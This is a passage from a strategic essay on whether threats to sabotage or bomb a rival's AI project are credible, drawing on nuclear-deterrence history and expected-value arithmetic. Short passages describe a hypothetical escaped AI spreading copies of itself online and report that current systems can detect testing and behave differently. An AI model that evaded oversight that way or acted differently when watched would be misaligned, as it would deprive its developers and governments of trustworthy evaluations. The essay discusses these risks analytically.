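The second finding is awkward for MAIM, whose supporters usually imagine the country that is behind threatening the one that is ahead. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI has seen what the technology can do, so its fear of a rival's AGI no longer rests purely on forecasts. It may also have better means of attack. If so, uncertainty would most weaken threats made by the country that is behind, even though it has the most to fear.

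Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument for MAIM. Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but Delaney is a critic of the argument and still did not find it hopeless. The estimate for Chinese action covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, and Delaney thinks the severe options much less likely than the mild ones, so the chance of a missile attack must be well below 60 per cent.

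### Whether a modest chance of destruction is enough

Supporters of the threat can reply that a government does not need to be confident of disaster. If a limited war would do a hundredth as much harm as the country's destruction, an attack that reduced the chance of destruction by more than one percentage point would be worth a limited war. By this reasoning, the one-in-eight chance in the earlier example is alarmingly high. Cautious politicians may require the very high confidence that Wildeford and Delaney demand, but a government that cared mainly about survival could act on much less.

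There is some precedent for accepting such risks. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain what they describe as a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest similarly think that a state might consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth accepting to avoid a threat to its existence. But the Cuban case is less similar to AI than it looks, because Kennedy was uncertain about Khrushchev's intentions but not about the weapons. American aircraft had photographed the missile sites, and everyone knew what a nuclear missile could do.

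The reply also holds only if the war stays limited. If bombing could start a nuclear war as destructive as the AI, the stakes are the same either way and the president has to compare probabilities. A 20% chance of such a war may be worth accepting to avoid a 50% chance of destruction by AI, but if the risk from AI were 5%, bombing would be the more dangerous choice. The probability of destruction by an AI that does not yet exist is even harder to estimate than the probability of nuclear war after an attack on a nuclear power.

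A strike might also only postpone the danger. If the rival rebuilt its project in two years, the threatening state would have accepted the whole risk of war for a delay. The delay would have some value, particularly if the two governments used it to negotiate, but much less than safety would.

A frightened government may also have options other than attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, inspired by measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Delaney notes that China might expect to catch up quickly or to keep stealing American models. Each of these would let a government hold back without accepting its fate. They need not be very reliable to look better than bombing a nuclear power, though a country with few researchers and little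 computing power would have fewer of them.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that only certainty could justify a strike. It is strongest when the target cannot retaliate severely, and weakest in a confrontation between the United States and China, the case that most worries writers on both sides of the debate.

### Secure nuclear forces as a limit on domination

The objections so far have granted that a rival with superintelligence could subjugate a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, question this in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", an essay for Foreign Affairs. They also discuss it in Rodriguez's *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb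 a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. While it keeps that capability, nobody can safely conquer it, even with superintelligence.

Their example, in the conversation with Rodriguez, is Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters Russians care about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Superintelligence might enormously widen the gap in wealth and conventional power without removing that limit.

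A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, shows how much protection a second strike gives. Let V be what the attacker gains by disarming its rival, D the damage it suffers in a nuclear war if the attempt fails, I the cost of mounting the attack, and π the probability of success. The attack breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

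An attack succeeds only if it destroys the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate, so one that missed a few submarines would count as a failure. If the attack costs nothing to mount, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a gain worth a ninth of the damage it risks, while one with a 10 per cent chance needs a gain worth nine times the damage. As the chance approaches zero, the required gain grows without limit.

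However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers the formula as a contrast. It says a state that loses an AGI race would have no credible second strike, because a rival with a controllable AGI would dominate the loser in every domain. That would follow only if AGI could overcome nuclear arsenals, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it could.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney notes that a state can physically isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even an exotic attack, such as tiny drones blocking the missiles' launch mechanisms, would probably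 miss some warheads, perhaps dozens. Delaney adds that a state might be able to defeat any rival and still consider the likely losses too great, especially if a few of its own cities remained in danger.

Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could threaten the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Military planners have long considered using nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and a successful first strike could end a war within hours. Writers who share this concern imagine AI finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building impenetrable missile defences.

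Fearon's countermeasures, even if possible in principle, might also arrive too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat the arsenal faster than anyone could modify it, and it is unclear whether modifications could protect existing systems at all. The paper argues that it would be safer to prepare many different means of attack.

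Neither side can settle this by experiment. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But the argument from nuclear forces can affect credibility without being certain. A government that trusts its submarines can wait to see what the rival's AI can do, and a target that knows of this trust will take threats of preventive war less seriously. Fear that the submarines have become vulnerable would make the threat more believable. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

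Nuclear forces also protect against some kinds of domination better than others. They are a plausible answer to invasion or nuclear blackmail, but Patell and Guest suggest that a state with powerful AI might also use skilful influence campaigns or devastating cyberattacks. A country could gradually lose its independence this way without any single attack that seemed to justify nuclear war. If it threatened a nuclear response to each one, it would be repeating the 1954 policy of massive retaliation, and its rival would have the same reasons to doubt the threat. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's Russian example is consistent with this, since Russia has leverage only over matters it cares about enough. Secure arsenals therefore make sudden subjugation less likely but help less against a slow loss of power, which would give a government less reason to launch a desperate attack on any particular day.

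### Why nuclear forces do not answer the fear of losing control

The threat of a second strike deters a government because the government has cities, people and a hold on power to lose. An AI that had escaped its makers might value none of these. Rendall and colleagues think such a system could spread copies of itself through the internet, leaving no homeland to attack. Bombing the country that built it would mostly punish people who were already its victims. Chinese submarines might deter Washington from using a superintelligence against China, but they would not stop the system from acting on its own.

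Delaney observes that, for Beijing, a misaligned American superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would be no better than a controlled one that Washington used to dominate the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument can make the first premise of the case for survival stakes much less likely when the fear is domination, but it does not affect that premise when the fear is loss of control.

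The objection from uncertainty remains. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. This uncertainty may also be harder to reduce than uncertainty about domination. A government worried about domination can count its rival's data centres, watch its armed forces and test its own defences, but one worried about loss of control needs to know what goals an AI has acquired, which even the AI's developers may not know. Rendall and colleagues note that current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Clean test results might therefore reassure the builder but no one else.

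A country making the threat would also gain less from a strike if it were developing similar systems itself. If the two countries' projects were equally likely to escape control, destroying the rival's would remove only about half the danger. The threatening country could remove the rest by stopping its own project.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertain stakes and disputed stakes affect the threat differently, though the objectors often treat them as one problem. If Washington and Beijing both think an American project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in China's subjugation, they are uncertain but they agree. American leaders can then work out roughly what risks China would accept to avoid that outcome, and the threat is as believable as China's willingness to act on a 10 per cent chance.

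Suppose Beijing puts the chance of disaster at 40 per cent and Washington puts it at 1 per cent. China is then more willing to strike, but the Americans may not realise it. If they assume that Beijing sees the danger much as they do, they will mistake a sincere warning for a bluff. Uncertainty mainly makes a state less willing to carry out its threat, but disagreement can lead the target to doubt a threat that the state is willing to carry out.

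American and Chinese leaders are bound to disagree somewhat about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage, which is one of the doubts that Patell and Guest list. American leaders who have no plan to subjugate China may think the question hardly arises. Chinese leaders cannot see those intentions and would have reason not to rely on them even if they could. Patell and Guest point out that governments change, that the people in them change their minds, and that a country's restraint while others can resist it reveals little about what it would do once they could not. The United States, as the target of the threat, can therefore be sincere about its peaceful aims and still underestimate how frightened China is.

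When the two sides fear loss of control, they are more likely to disagree about engineering. The builders know what precautions they have taken and may have staked their careers on them. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in controlling less advanced systems could make governments and companies complacent. Complacency would reduce the builder's fear but not necessarily its rival's, because the rival has no control over the precautions and little means of checking them.

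More evidence about AI would make the two governments less uncertain and might bring their views together, but the target also needs evidence of how the threatener sees the danger. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a real one for another bluff. Delaney thinks climbing the escalation ladder gradually could correct that mistake. Press's findings offer some reassurance about the old warnings, but they also imply that Washington would still try to judge China's stakes, which would themselves be in dispute.

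This also explains how Mazarr and his RAND colleagues can call the threat incredible and still warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of hasty or mistaken attacks comes from racing towards superintelligence, and would exist whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but that does not make the threat more credible. A target that thought the danger from superintelligence was remote could dismiss every warning and carry on, while the state making the threat thought the danger was imminent and prepared to attack.

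## The Gaullist doubt about risking one's survival for an ally

Most governments that feared a foreign AI project could do little to stop it themselves. Japan, Poland and Canada have no nuclear weapons and far fewer means of sabotage than the United States or China, so they would have to ask a stronger ally to threaten the project on their behalf. Others might not believe that ally. French leaders argued through much of the Cold War that a country will risk destruction only to save itself, and that no country should rely on another country's nuclear threat to protect it.

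### What de Gaulle asked Kennedy

According to a well-known story, Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy in Paris in 1961 whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), the American record of their talk about NATO, includes the argument behind this question at length but not the phrase itself, although officials have kept several passages secret.

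De Gaulle argued that the United States had almost a monopoly of nuclear weapons when the alliance was founded, but that by 1961 each superpower could destroy the other. A president would therefore find it extremely hard to order a nuclear attack, particularly if the Soviets invaded with conventional forces alone. De Gaulle thought the United States would use the bomb only when it felt its own territory was directly threatened, and that the same was true of the Soviet Union and would be true of France. He doubted that the Soviets believed the American guarantee, and he was not certain that the Americans did. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," he told Kennedy, and then asked how anyone could be sure. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know when he would use the weapons.

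Kennedy argued, in effect, that America's own survival was at stake in Europe. If an enemy took over Europe's resources and manpower, he said, the United States would face certain defeat, so defending Europe and defending America were the same thing. American troops were in Europe to make the Soviets understand that an attack on it would be "physically and automatically" an attack on the United States. Kennedy's claim was reasonable, but the loss of West Germany would have threatened the United States only indirectly, through whatever came next, and a president could always hope to stop the enemy later.

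He also asked de Gaulle how France, once it had nuclear weapons, would convince the Germans that it would use them for Germany. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to German defence than America did to French defence. This was a sensible answer, but it made de Gaulle's doubt a matter of degree. If a protector is close enough to the danger, an ally's survival may matter to it almost as much as its own.

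### Gallois's rule and Aron's reply

Pierre Gallois, a French air force officer who worked at NATO's military headquarters in the 1950s, told the American broadcaster WGBH that nobody there had doubted the American guarantee while Soviet weapons could not reach America, because the risk to the Americans was small. But he said it was easy to foresee that in ten years the Americans would be as exposed as the Europeans and would try to reduce their commitments. General Lauris Norstad, an American commander, agreed and told him to warn his government. Gallois spent four hours one night talking to the prime minister, Guy Mollet, who pointed out that he had just campaigned for disarmament. By Gallois's account, the government nevertheless decided in July 1956 that France would develop its own bomb.

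In *The balance of terror*, Gallois argued that when two nations have nuclear weapons, neither can change the status quo by force, even if their arsenals are very unequal. He thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an aggressor because the damage it could do outweighs anything the aggressor could gain by conquering a medium-sized country. Kirkus Reviews found some truth in the thesis but thought much of the book untenable. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* quotes de Gaulle's similar remark in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake".

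Gallois also held that a nuclear threat is believable only in defence of the nation that makes it. In *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, the British historian Lawrence Freedman (2025) describes the same premise in French policy, which treated alliances as untenable in the nuclear age because no state would commit suicide for another. De Gaulle did not go quite that far. He took France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but kept it in the alliance. No other European country followed. Freedman explains that the others doubted they would ever need the Americans to fight a nuclear war for them and could not afford the alternative, though they were not especially confident that the Americans would do it.

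The French sociologist Raymond Aron wrote the foreword to the English edition of Gallois's book, but he disagreed with its conclusion about alliances. He argued in *The Great Debate* that Gallois had turned a real doubt into an absolute rule. An American president might well hesitate, but Soviet leaders could not count on it, and even a small chance of nuclear war was a strong reason not to attack. Aron thought a French bomb might be useful insurance against an unpredictable future, but he did not think it could replace the alliance. TIME's *Books* (1965), a notice of the English edition of *The Great Debate*, highlights his observation that the great powers had committed themselves to a war of bluff in which nobody must ever call the bluff.

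Gallois's rule also left a difficulty, because even a threat made to save one's own country may be hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy that country. If the Soviet army invaded France and France destroyed Moscow in reply, the Soviet Union could kill almost everyone in France, whereas most of the population would survive an occupation, however terrible. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1962 that small independent nuclear forces were "lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He had an interest in saying so, since Washington wanted to keep control of the alliance's weapons, but the difficulty is real.

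### How the allies tried to repair the guarantee

NATO's main remedy was to make it hard for an American president to stay out of a European war. Freedman, in *The Primacy of Alliance*, counts 300,000 American troops and about 7,000 short-range nuclear weapons in Europe during the Cold War. Many of those soldiers would have died in a Soviet invasion, and a president could hardly have ignored their deaths. Commanders might also have fired the short-range weapons in the confusion of battle. Schelling called this kind of danger a "threat that leaves something to chance". Soviet leaders only had to believe that a large war in Europe might escalate out of control, not that a president would calmly choose nuclear war.

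Freedman thinks that this worked well enough on Moscow, but that no new weapon could have solved the underlying problem while the Soviets could retaliate. The best solution was a conventional army strong enough to stop an invasion, but the allies considered it too expensive.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964, worked on a political remedy. He and McNamara set up a group in which allied defence ministers could plan together for the use of nuclear weapons, and NATO replaced Dulles's massive retaliation with flexible response, a ladder of smaller steps. Healey was scathing about the results in a later interview with WGBH, saying that the European members could not agree on any use of the weapons, not even nuclear land mines in the mountain passes between the Soviet Union and Turkey, where the explosions would have harmed no civilians.

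Healey's better-known remark, from his memoirs, is that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. The figures are illustrative, but the two sides did face different risks. A Soviet leader who ignored a small chance of nuclear war would have risked Soviet cities to gain some territory, while West Germans who relied on a promise that was unlikely to be kept risked their own country.

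American leaders gave the Europeans some cause for concern. Christian Herter said at his 1959 Senate confirmation hearing for secretary of state that he could not conceive of a president starting an all-out nuclear war unless the United States itself was in danger of devastation. Ten years later President Nixon told his advisers privately, "Nuclear umbrella in NATO is a lot of crap." Freedman adds that it was simpler for the Europeans to say they felt reassured, as long as nobody said such things in public and Moscow remained cautious.

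Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, argued that the problem had since reversed. In their view, America's allies in Asia and Europe now trusted it but worried that its adversaries did not believe it. A Japanese participant in one of their discussions was sure that Washington would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but said, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." Retaliation is of little use to an ally that the first attack has destroyed, so the ally wants the attack to be deterred.

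Luebkemeier (2025) argues that a protector's commitment must be credible to the adversary, reassuring to the ally, and tolerable to the protector itself. Because a state puts its own defence first, its commitment to an ally is never quite a guarantee.

### Macron's offer to France's neighbours

France has recently begun to offer other countries the kind of protection that de Gaulle doubted. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence" at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. According to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, the policy includes the first increase in the number of French warheads since 1992. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists seven countries to which France might temporarily send aircraft from its nuclear forces: Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Allies would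 also take part in French nuclear exercises. Macron presented the change as a response to several simultaneous threats. According to Adnkronos' *Macron, 'now advanced nuclear deterrence'* (2026), he said France would introduce it gradually and with full respect for its own sovereignty.

The idea that France might have vital interests abroad goes back to a 1972 defence white paper, according to Fayet (2026) in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*. Macron added a practical way to show those interests. French aircraft on a Polish runway would serve some of the same purpose as Kennedy's soldiers in Germany, although France could fly them home in a crisis.

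Macron kept the most Gaullist part of the doctrine. Barone (2026), in *More warheads, less transparency*, reports that France will not share the decision to launch, its assessment of the risk, or the definition of its vital interests. A Polish leader therefore cannot know whether France would see an attack on Poland as a threat to those interests. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) calls the offer Gaullist policy updated for a more unstable world, and says it is partly meant to stop other countries from seeking their own bombs.

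Most of the other responses were favourable but limited. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée*, from Brussels, calls the policy a realistic complement to NATO's nuclear deterrence, and ICDS's *Macron adds European flavour to French deterrence* (2026), from Tallinn, praises a strong vision of a Europe ready to defend itself. An American response, *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* (2026), says that a second capital in the alliance making its own nuclear decisions is useful but no meaningful replacement for the American guarantee. Marc Finaud, of a French disarmament group, objects that Macron has retreated from de Gaulle's doctrine and made the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

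Kennedy's question about the Germans is still hard to answer. Pranay Vaddi and Vipin Narang, whom Freedman quotes, argued in 2025 that Britain and France would have strong incentives to "sit out" a nuclear conflict in eastern Europe to protect their own people, and that Russia knows this. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais has given de Gaulle's answer that a nearby protector may be more believable than a distant one.

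This debate is about Russia and the reliability of the United States. Freedman, Santoro and Glosserman do not mention AI, and de Gaulle, Gallois, Aron and Healey did not have it in mind, so applying their arguments to AI projects is a reconstruction.

### When a nuclear state threatens on its own behalf

Gallois's rule supports the survival argument when a nuclear state fears for its own survival. If China believed that an American AI project would destroy or subjugate it, its nuclear threat would be the one kind that Gallois thought others should believe. China's arsenal could be smaller than America's, as long as it could do more harm than the project was worth.

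That last condition is harder to meet than it was for France. Military Periscope describes the official French doctrine, proportional deterrence, as assuming that a small nuclear power can deter a larger one because even a few weapons would do so much damage. This was plausible because conquering France was a limited prize, and no Soviet leader would have given up Moscow for it. The owner of a superintelligence might expect to dominate the world, or at least to prevent a rival from doing so. By de Gaulle's formula, deterring an aggressor with more at stake would take a larger threat.

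The same applies to Healey's five per cent. If the target would lose a hundred times as much in a nuclear war as it hoped to gain, about a one-in-a-hundred chance of war would be enough to deter it. If it would lose only twice as much, the chance would have to be about one in three. A government that attacked the project itself could partly escape this problem, because a successful attack would take away what the target hoped to gain as well as cause damage. This supports precise sabotage, but not the threats against cities on which Gallois relied.

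### A rival's project that mainly endangers allies

Suppose a Chinese project is a few months from producing an AI that could paralyse Japan's armed forces and economy. The Japanese government asks Washington to threaten the project's data centre. American officials believe Japan's warning, but they think their submarines and their own AI projects will keep the United States safe.

This could easily happen if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that superintelligence would not overcome secure nuclear forces. These forces mainly protect their owners. The more secure the American arsenal is, the less reason a president has to fear a Chinese AI, and the more the danger falls on countries without nuclear weapons. The best argument that the great powers' survival is not at stake therefore does little to reassure their allies, and it makes the threat those allies need less believable.

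Santoro and Glosserman quote a Chinese strategist who said that territory in East Asia is a vital interest for China, whereas America's main interest there is the credibility of its promises. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, argues that extended deterrence is more likely to fail when the ally's fate is not vital to the protector. In this example, China might think its survival depended on finishing the project, and it would notice that the United States was risking Los Angeles to keep a promise to Japan.

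Kennedy's remedy would not help much. Troops in Germany made the guarantee more believable because an invading army would have had to fight them, but a Chinese company can train an AI in Inner Mongolia without going near an American soldier. The United States could put another 50,000 troops in Japan and still face the same free choice about whether to bomb the data centre. No battle could escalate out of control until the United States started one, so chance would play very little part in whether the threat was carried out.

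The patron could still do a good deal short of bombing, because it can take the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder even when its own survival is not at stake. An American government might sabotage the project to protect its trade with Japan or its reputation in Asia. But if sabotage failed and Japan asked for more, Japan would face the whole danger while the United States took on most of the new risk. Joint exercises and shared intelligence might help the two governments agree about how close the danger was, but they would not make the danger equal for both countries.

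If Japan feared instead that China would lose control of the AI, the United States would be in as much danger as Japan and would be acting to save itself. De Gaulle's answer about the Rhine would also no longer be convincing, because distance would not make the protector any safer. The Gaullist doubt applies mainly to domination, which can ruin the ally without harming its protector. When the fear is loss of control, the remaining problem is whether the protector shares it.

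### Data centres on an ally's soil

A patron may also have to protect an AI project, including some sites abroad, from attack by a rival that feels threatened. Chatham House describes countries that commit fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for access, security and lower costs. It gives the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in the American Stargate programme, as an example. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see AI infrastructure as an important source of power and want democracies to build it quickly.

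Suppose the United States trains its most advanced AI at a site in the Gulf and China threatens to destroy it. China would be acting out of fear for its own survival, so by Gallois's rule its threat is the believable one. The United States would be promising to respond to an attack on another country's territory, and Schelling's comparison between California and France suggests that Beijing would think such an attack less dangerous than the same attack in Texas. A project abroad is therefore easier to threaten, even if it is wholly American in ownership and purpose.

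The American stake would still be larger than it was at Quemoy. The site might hold the country's best AI and tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and American engineers would work there. Their presence could have some of the effect of Kennedy's troops, especially if an attack killed many of them. But China could warn them to leave, or attack through the power supply or the software. The president's reasons to retaliate would then be as doubtful as after the loss of a data centre at home, and weaker still if Washington had kept copies of the AI.

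The host would see things differently. Missiles that missed the data centre could hit the host's cities, and the host would lose the electricity, income and importance that had made it accept the site. It might want a firmer promise than the Americans would give, much as the Europeans did in Healey's account. Or it might decide that hosting the project had made it less safe and ask the Americans to move it.

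Air defences, hardened buildings and spare power supplies would deter by denial, which is more convincing than a promise to retaliate. Washington could also train its most dangerous systems on American soil and leave its allies with data centres for everyday use. That would remove the most tempting target from allied territory, but it would give the allies less influence over the project that mattered most.

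### A middle power that fears its patron's project

The ally may fear the patron's own AI most. Writers on AI usually call such an ally a middle power, roughly a country with substantial resources that cannot keep up with the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition.

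Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, examined this position in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that AI eventually automates most AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. In their model, a middle power can neither compete with the superpowers nor stop them by itself. It may resort to what they call a Vassal's Wager, allying itself with one superpower and hoping that superpower wins.

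The wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals and then respects the ally's sovereignty, though nobody could force it to. If the patron had an 80 per cent chance at each of these four steps, given success at the earlier ones, the ally would have about a 41 per cent chance of coming through safely. The patron's promises would help least at the last step because, according to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" against a patron with superintelligence. De Gaulle worried that America would be too afraid of Soviet power to keep its word, whereas this patron would have nothing to fear from breaking its word.

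By Gallois's rule, middle powers with nuclear weapons should be able to make threats on their own behalf. Conjecture's researchers agree that such states could try to deter dangerous AI development, but expect this deterrence to be very shaky because the states' red lines would be "hazy and terminal". The lines would be hazy because nobody could say exactly which advance in AI had crossed them. By "terminal" the researchers mean that the threat could not grow in small steps. A French president who objected to an American training run could protest or threaten nuclear war, but would have few convincing options in between. An American president would find it hard to believe that France would risk its own destruction over a computer program, particularly if France had lived under American protection for decades.

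Britain would be in a still weaker position. Freedman points out that the United States maintains the missiles Britain's deterrent depends on, and that Britain would run into difficulties about six months after a break with Washington. France's forces are independent of the Americans, as de Gaulle wanted, but he was thinking of an America that failed to help, not one that had become the danger. France, like its neighbours, also lacks an AI programme to match America's. If the threat came from an American AI project, France might share Germany's danger more fully than it would if Russia attacked.

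Other countries have economic weapons. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the AI industry and could delay the superpowers' projects by cutting them off, although Conjecture's researchers expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks that using this leverage would be economically suicidal, but that governments might do it if the next few years went badly enough and they saw no other choice. The survival argument therefore applies to economic threats as well as nuclear ones. A Dutch threat to halt exports might be much easier to believe if the country's leaders thought they were about to lose everything anyway than if the Netherlands were prospering.

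Conjecture and ControlAI, a campaign group, have since proposed that middle powers act together. Members of a coalition would restrict trade with any country that pursued dangerous AI research, and would jointly increase the sanctions, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of both the world's population and its economic output. Acting together is meant to spread the superpowers' retaliation across all the members.

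Leicht admires the proposal's honesty but considers it politically impossible. Middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage the digital infrastructure of an "erstwhile ally", they could not back out once the confrontation began, and any member that defected would gain a lot. Leicht sees a "Gaullist moment", a revival of national ambition, in many of these countries and expects them to use their limited leverage for their own interests.

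De Gaulle's doubt applies inside the coalition too. If Washington threatened to ruin only Canada, the other members would have to decide how much they would suffer for Canada's sake. They could answer that they were defending themselves as well, since a superintelligence would endanger them all. But each would be tempted to leave the sanctions to the others, because its own sanctions would do little to make it safer. A superpower that understood this would try to buy off the members one at a time.

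Forethought, a research organisation, suggests bargaining with the patron instead. The allies might obtain a way to switch off American data centres, or have the Americans build the centres where they would be easy to attack. Forethought also suggests that allies with nuclear weapons keep a second-strike capability, and that all the allies press for a superintelligence that would refuse to crush middle powers. An ally that could switch off the data centres would not have to convince anyone that it was willing to risk its survival. But it would need to make the bargain while the patron still wanted something from it, and to be sure that the switch would still work once the AI was much cleverer than the switch's installers.

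## When a government would gain by carrying out the threat

Kaufmann tested a threat by asking whether the threatener would lose more by carrying it out than by letting the enemy have its way. Simple arithmetic shows how much fear for a country's survival changes the answer when the enemy is building a superintelligence. The comparison is a reconstruction, and its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what figures a real government would use.

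### Comparing a strike with waiting

Let p be the chance that a rival's bid will ruin the threatening country if nobody interferes, and let L be the loss the country would then suffer. A strike removes a share e of that danger, so its benefit is e × p × L. It also brings a chance r of nuclear war, which would cost the country W. Striking pays when

e × p × L > r × W, or p > (r × W) / (e × L).

L and W measure how much leaders want to avoid each outcome, not deaths or money. If L is 100 and W is 80, a leader would be indifferent between a certain nuclear war and an 80 per cent chance of ruin by AI. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) used numbers in the same way to describe which gambles American and Soviet leaders would accept.

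The table compares four actions, with W at 80 in every row.

| Action | L | e | r | Striking pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strike that removes most of the danger | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Limited strike that only delays the project | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear strike on the project | 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 (impossible) |
| Nuclear retaliation over a small island | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 24 (impossible) |

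The island example illustrates the problem with massive retaliation. The island is certain to be lost if the government does nothing, and retaliating would recover the whole loss, so p and e are both 1. But the government would gain only 1 by retaliating and lose an expected 24 from the risk of nuclear war. It would gain on balance only if the chance of nuclear war were below one in 80.

By contrast, if a limited strike on an AI project carries a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, a government gains by striking once it sees more than a 13 per cent chance that the project will lead to ruin. Leaders could therefore gain by bombing a project they were fairly sure was harmless.

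This result depends heavily on how well the strike works, and past attacks on nuclear programmes caused delays of very different lengths. If the rival can rebuild, so that bombing removes only a tenth of the danger, p has to exceed 0.8, and few governments would be that sure of a forecast. A weak measure can still be worth taking if it is safe enough. For example, a cyberattack that removed a tenth of the danger with a one-in-a-hundred chance of nuclear war would be worthwhile once p exceeded 0.08.

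Higher stakes do much less to make a nuclear strike worthwhile, because such a strike raises the chance of nuclear war to nine in ten. The required p is 1.2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the formula counts ruin by war and ruin by AI separately, even though a country can be ruined only once. If a nuclear war would also end the danger from AI, the required p falls to 0.75. But a government whose p was that high would still prefer the limited strike. At p = 0.9, waiting has an expected cost of 90, a nuclear strike about 76 and a limited strike about 40.

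Survival stakes can therefore make a limited strike credible without making nuclear retaliation credible. Dulles's threat combined a small L with a large r, and fear for the country's survival changes only L. A government that answered an AI project with the kind of attack Dulles threatened would still face a large r, and so would still have most of his credibility problem.

Burdette and Demelash used similar variables in their study of preventive war. Here, p and L reflect the shift in power that leaders expect, e reflects the effectiveness of an attack, and r and W reflect what the attacker risks losing. Their remaining variable, a belief that conflict is inevitable, lowers r, because r should count only the extra risk of war that the strike creates. If leaders put the chance of nuclear war at 5 per cent without a limited strike and 10 per cent with one, r is 0.05 and the required p falls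 to about 0.07. Worsening relations could therefore make a strike more attractive even if the rival's AI project had not changed.

The target also has to consider how much the threatener would gain. At p = 0.15, the first strike in the table beats waiting by only 1 point, compared with 22 points at p = 0.5. The target does not know which p the threatener is using. If it suspects that p is near 0.15, it might reasonably bet that the strike will not come, because a slightly lower estimate would make waiting the better choice.

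Ellsberg treated the size of such a gap as a measure of how reliable deterrence was. He was considering a Soviet decision about whether to attack, and he listed ways deterrence could fail even if American calculations suggested it would hold. American estimates might be badly mistaken, circumstances might change, or Soviet leaders might act on impulse or lose control of their subordinates. He thought a larger gap made each of these less likely to lead to an attack. By the same reasoning, a threat against an AI project is most believable when the government making it would gain by striking under almost any plausible estimate, not just its own best guess.

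### Preventing the loss or punishing it afterwards

A strike helps only while it can still reduce the danger. Suppose the rival has finished its superintelligence, kept control of it and copied it to sites all over the country. Bombing the original data centre would remove almost none of the danger, and Mazarr expects that a state in the rival's position could block the attack anyway. With e at zero, the benefit is zero however large L is. Like Eisenhower if Quemoy had fallen, the government would be deciding whether to risk nuclear war to punish something it could no longer undo.

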